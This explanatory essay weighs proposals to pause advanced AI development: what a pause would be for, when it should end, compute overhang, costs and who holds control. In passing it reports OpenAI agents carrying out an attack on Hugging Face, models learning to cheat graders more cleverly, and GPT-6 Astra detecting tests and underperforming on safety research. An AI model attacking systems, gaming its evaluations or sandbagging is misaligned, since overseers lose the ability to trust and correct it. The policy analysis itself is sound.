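On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded on X an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. He quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had described the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack forming hierarchies, with many knowingly sacrificing themselves for shared goals. Patel objected to how Sanders used his words. He asked, "Pause to do what?" and said he thought pausing right now would make an AI takeover more likely.

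Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that Patel would support a pause to make sure the AIs about to set off an intelligence explosion were well monitored, robustly aligned (meaning they reliably did what people intended) and capable enough to align their successors. He also warned that a global pause would be hard to sustain and that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating in the meantime.

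Patel's last condition counts against pausing today. If a pause does most good once AI can help align its successors, pausing before then uses up political goodwill and gains little. Sanders had not really explained what a pause would be for. According to The Rundown's *Sanders takes his global AI pause proposal to Fox News*, an article he wrote two days earlier left open how governments would enforce a pause and when work could resume. His bill would end the pause once a new department had staff and rules, which gives officials a task during the pause but doesn't give scientists one.

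### What could people do with the time?

Paul Christiano gave Patel a more specific answer in November. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes it as a pause on algorithmic progress until the companies can secure their model weights and research secrets. Christiano expects that developers will need to slow down at some point during an intelligence explosion. If China could steal the strongest model halfway through, a developer that saw its models going wrong could no longer risk stopping.

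Security is a good purpose for a pause because engineers know roughly what the work involves and can test the result, though it may still take a long time. In 2024, RAND, a research institute, described five levels of security for model weights and judged that developers could not yet reach the highest, which would withstand the most capable states. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could protect a model from those states if it runs across the big cloud companies' data centers, but he gives a model kept inside its developer at least some chance. If he is right, Christiano's condition would also limit how widely developers could sell their best models.

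Alignment is a much less definite job. Christiano thinks that better grading of models' work, and fixes for tasks where cheating earns a high score, will help with the next few generations of models. But he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. Christiano and Wiblin note that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The remaining hope is that AIs will solve the problem themselves during the intelligence explosion, when people would have the least time to check their answers.

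Amodei is betting that an "extra year or two" for making models safe can achieve a lot. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. Both could be right. If the risk of disaster were 40%, two more years might halve it, which would be a great improvement but still leave a 20% risk.

Anthropic moved staff into safety work during its delay, and Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress want government incentives for similar transfers. These measures answer Patel's question without a general halt. But six weeks is too short to show whether the extra staff will solve anything harder than software bugs.

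### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what people might do with more than a decade. Its authors, who include Thomas Larsen, Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, call their proposal Plan A. In their announcement, they present it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and say that in the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments did nothing. The outline below combines ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* with *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*.

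1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop training new models. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and checks confirm that data centers only run models that already exist.
2. By 2030 most countries have joined a consortium. After long negotiations, training resumes under "total research transparency", which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Dozens of companies around the world catch up.
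3. From 2030 to 2035 AI improves, but only up to the level of top human experts, and countries put it to work in stages.
4. From 2035 to 2039 the ceiling stays in place. Researchers try to perfect methods for training honest, altruistic AI and for verifying that they have succeeded.
5. From 2040, if the methods work, governments relax the limits. AIs check each new generation as development proceeds to superintelligence.

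The first of the plan's two halts gives governments time to negotiate. The second holds AI at a level where it can do expert research but, its authors hope, people can still control it, so it comes close to the pause that Patel said he would support.

Christiano wants developers to lock their research away, while Plan A would have them publish their algorithms, because the two proposals rely on different things to hold rivals back. A company or country that stops alone depends on its lead, and leaked methods would shorten that lead. Under Plan A, both powers have accepted inspection of their chips, so secret methods would mostly make each suspect the other. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that openness would let people learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them. But people working on a hidden project could read the same papers.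 Plan A tries to discourage cheating with "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on nuclear deterrence that puts each country's chips at risk.

*Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, reports that a complete and permanent pause, called Plan S, was considered and rejected. It would almost certainly collapse within a few years or decades, perhaps when relations between countries were worse, and a longer pause gives secret projects more time. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would also give its owner a bigger advantage if everyone else had paused than if legal, expert-level AI were widespread.

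Plan A's biggest problem is now its timing. Its authors chose 2029 for the deal in a scenario where superintelligence was due in 2030, but four months later they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Lifland therefore now advises pausing first and negotiating afterwards. Even if the two countries signed in time, the five-year hold from 2035 would have to last much longer than the agreements that were sustainable in Gan's model.

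### When should a pause end?

Proposals use several different conditions, and each could fail in either direction.

| Condition | Who decides | How the pause could end too soon | How it could last too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | The people who write the agreement | The date arrives before the work is finished | Governments keep extending it |
| Secure weights | Security testers | The testers miss a weakness | Attackers improve as fast as defenders |
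| A safety case | Auditors or a regulator | They accept a weak argument | Nobody can write a strong one |
| Scientific consensus | Scientists | Governments consult only the scientists who agree with them | A sizable minority keeps objecting |
| Public consent | Voters or legislatures | People want the benefits and discount the risk | People distrust AI however safe it becomes |

A date is the easiest condition to check, but it has no connection with the danger. It does make clear what everyone is agreeing to, which may matter more than precision when two rival powers are negotiating.

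A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a rule under which companies must convince outside auditors that a model is safe enough before deploying it. He objects that the rule would act too late and would do nothing about dangerous methods stolen from a company before it deployed anything. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would fall back on their own judgment while companies pressed them to approve.

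That second objection also applies to making a safety case the condition for ending a pause. Testing can't solve the problem. If a model has probability p of causing a disaster on each task, the probability that it causes none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below one in a million, testers need about three million tests without a failure. A company might manage that many for ordinary errors, but the calculation doesn't hold for a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test.

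Scientists are far from a consensus on how dangerous advanced AI would be. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Many of the others put the chance much lower. A pause might narrow the disagreement by giving researchers time to study existing models, but a majority of scientists can still be wrong.

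Voters can decide how much risk they are willing to bear, though not how large the risk is. They may not be ready to make that decision. Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discussed this problem in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode whose subtitle is a warning that if developers pause now, "people still won't understand what's at stake". That lack of understanding is also an argument against racing ahead, since people who don't understand the danger can't meaningfully consent to it.

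Critics often ask how anyone would know when it was safe to end a pause. A reply to the LessWrong post *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* points out that people who favor continued development face the same question at every step, although continuing does also show whether people survive each step. The reply is fair, but it doesn't tell a regulator what to look for. Combining conditions would help. For example, a government could require secure model weights and a safety case before any restart, and let the legislature decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

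### Does safety research need stronger models?

Events have partly supported the complaint that the models of 2023 were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them. GPT-6 Astra often detects when it is being tested, and researchers could not have studied how such a model behaves in those cases if nobody had built one.

The objection is weaker today because existing models misbehave in many ways that researchers have not yet fixed. Researchers have also learned things from small models that hold for large ones. Anthropic researchers, for instance, worked out how a language model continues a pattern from earlier in the text by studying models with only two layers, then found signs of the same mechanism in bigger models. The LessWrong reply adds that theoretical work on alignment has received very little effort, and that developers could resume slowly if that work turned out to need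 more advanced AI.

Patel's case for waiting is stronger if AI can do the safety research. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats automated alignment research as one of the main ways to shorten the time safety work needs at each stage of development. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself. Suppose a safety problem would take people 20 years to solve. If AI made them ten times as fast, a two-year pause would be enough, but without that AI they would finish only a tenth of the work in that time.

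The best evidence that such AI is possible comes from the experiment in which Anthropic's agents studied how a weak model can supervise a strong one. OpenAI researchers had introduced this test in 2023 as a substitute for people supervising a superintelligence. The measure is

(S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak model's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the weak one's answers, and C is the strong model's accuracy when it trains on correct answers. If W is 60% and C is 80%, the human researchers' score of 23% corresponds to an S of about 65%, and the agents' 97% to about 79%.

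The agents made fast progress on C, but researchers need the correct answers to calculate it. They wouldn't have those answers when supervising a superintelligence, which is the case that matters most. Agents failed in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments, where they had to choose a direction and judge the outcome without such a number. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, also reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If AI generally speeds up capability research more than safety research, waiting for stronger models would make the problem worse.

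There could be more than one pause. An early one could produce inspectors, secure data centers and better-aligned models, which would make a second pause more useful when AI could do more of the research. Bostrom's worry about a pointless first pause still applies, but these results would be visible.

### A jump when the pause ends

Patel also worried that chips would pile up, which AI researchers call a compute overhang. If companies keep installing chips but aren't allowed to train on them, they could train a far larger model as soon as the limit ends. Better methods could pile up in the same way.

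The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of the size of the jump. Suppose the best score rises 15 points a year, half because of more computing and half because of better methods. The computing half fits the earlier estimates that ten times as much computing adds 15 points and that the world's stock of AI chips grows tenfold in two years.

| What continues during the pause | Jump after a two-year pause | Jump after a five-year pause |
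|---|---|---|
| Neither chips nor research | None | None |
| Chips only | 15 points, or one year's usual progress | 37.5 points, or two and a half years' |
| Chips and research | 30 points, or two years' | 75 points, or five years' |

In the last row, developers end up where they would have been without a pause, and in the other rows they stay behind, so by this arithmetic a pause doesn't bring superintelligence forward. The harm would come from the speed of the change. Society might have to cope with two years' worth of new abilities in the few months a training run takes, and safety researchers would have no intermediate models to learn from.

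These figures probably overstate the jump. Companies would buy fewer chips if they could only run existing models on them, and a developer can't immediately use ten times as much computing power, because it must first gather data, connect the chips and fix whatever breaks at the new scale. But AI that had improved during the pause could make the jump larger by speeding up research. Nobody has direct evidence of how large the jump would be, since no pause in frontier AI has lasted more than a few weeks.

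A government could avoid a jump by raising the training limit gradually. If the limit doubled every six months, it would take more than three years to allow runs 100 times as large. But inspectors would have to enforce the rising limit as strictly as the original one, so an overhang is most dangerous when a pause collapses because one country has cheated or a new president has canceled the rules. The safest precaution is to stop chips from accumulating, as MIRI's draft allows, though owners and manufacturers would bear the cost.

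### Would the least careful developer take the lead?

A pause that only cautious developers join lets reckless ones move ahead, and how far ahead depends on who is outside the pause. An American company that stops alone has rivals a few months behind, but if every American company stopped, Chinese developers would probably need longer to catch up. Mowshowitz thinks people worry far too much about rivals overtaking the top American companies, even if those companies paused for a substantial period.

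Theft of model weights could make the lead worthless whether or not anyone pauses. Christiano puts security first for this reason. The same risk weakens the case for racing to stay ahead, because a company that races without protecting its weights is paying to develop a model that others can steal.

The least careful developer could also be a government. Bostrom warned that an exemption for national security might push AI development from civilian companies into the military. Negotiators might find such an exemption hard to refuse, because neither country's armed forces would welcome inspectors. A pause with that exemption could leave the most dangerous work to secret military projects, which would face less scrutiny from journalists, outside evaluators and their own staff.

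Lifland's plan limits the potential loss by having the US resume development if talks fail and China seems determined to race. But American leaders would have to recognize in time that the talks had failed, which is difficult when China has strong reasons to prolong them.

### The cost of waiting for cures

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The subject is personal for him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago.

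About 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.75 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, the reduction would have to be larger because he assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, more than three times the real rate.

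By the same calculation, the ten years that Plan A adds before superintelligence would have to lower the risk by about 7.5 percentage points. ITmedia reports that its authors put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10–30%. The delay is easy to justify if the risk is 30%, but if it is 10%, the delay would have to remove three quarters of it.

This overstates the harm of a pause, because medicine would keep advancing. Rodriguez argues that today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Slow clinical trials would delay some cures even without a pause. Plan A permits AI as good as the top human experts from 2035, which might find many of the cures Amodei hopes for.

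The economy would still grow very fast under Plan A. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year while only 8% of Americans do paid work. "We're not exactly de-growthers", Kokotajlo told Semafor. According to ITmedia, each American would receive a dividend of about $1 million a year by 2035. That totals about $340 trillion, more than ten times what the American economy produces in a year today. The figure follows from the scenario's assumptions about robots, for which there is no precedent.

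An immediate halt that held AI at its present level would offer much less. Companies have ordered chips because they expect stronger models, and many people's pensions depend on those companies' shares. MIRI's team accepts that its proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets and mean giving up useful abilities. Existing models would still earn money, so investors would not lose everything, but the losses would be immediate and people would not be able to see the benefits if the pause worked.

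### Who would hold the controls?

A government that can stop anyone from training a powerful model has a great deal of power, including knowledge of where the chips are, what scientists are working on and which projects have permission. MIRI's team concedes that its proposed agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but considers them less dangerous than the present course. A race could also put a few people in charge of everyone else. *AI 2027* ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

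Plan A proposes letting dozens of companies catch up, publishing their research, and placing chips and robot factories in other countries. These measures would make it harder for one company or government to dominate. Inside the United States, however, most people would live on payments from the state. They would have no jobs to strike from and little taxable income, so they would have less influence over a government that wanted to cut those payments. The plan would need safeguards for their votes as strong as its safeguards for chips.

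Privileges granted by a treaty can last a long time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized five nuclear powers in 1970, and the same five still have that status. If the United States and China wrote the rules of an AI pause and reserved the right to approve exceptions, other countries would reasonably expect to wait decades for an equal say.

### A temporary ban that never ends

The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season and to review the decision by 1990. The moratorium is still in force. Norway objected to it and continues to hunt whales legally, and Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. The example supports the fears that an AI pause would outlast its original purpose and that countries would leave it. Whales benefited from the moratorium even though some countries kept hunting, but a single country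 could make a ban on superintelligence fail completely.

The moratoria on recombinant DNA research and on American funding for dangerous virus experiments did end. In both cases, the affected scientists wanted to resume their work and had replacement rules to argue for. AI companies would press much harder to resume than whalers could, because they are far richer and governments want what they make. A permanent halt is therefore less likely than an early restart, unless an accident turns the public firmly against AI.

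The agreement's rules for ending the pause would also matter. If the pause lapses unless both governments renew it, either can end it by doing nothing. A pause that continues until both agree to lift it lets either government prolong it, at least on paper, long after the other thinks the danger has passed. A country that is behind in AI might prefer this second arrangement while it catches up in chips.
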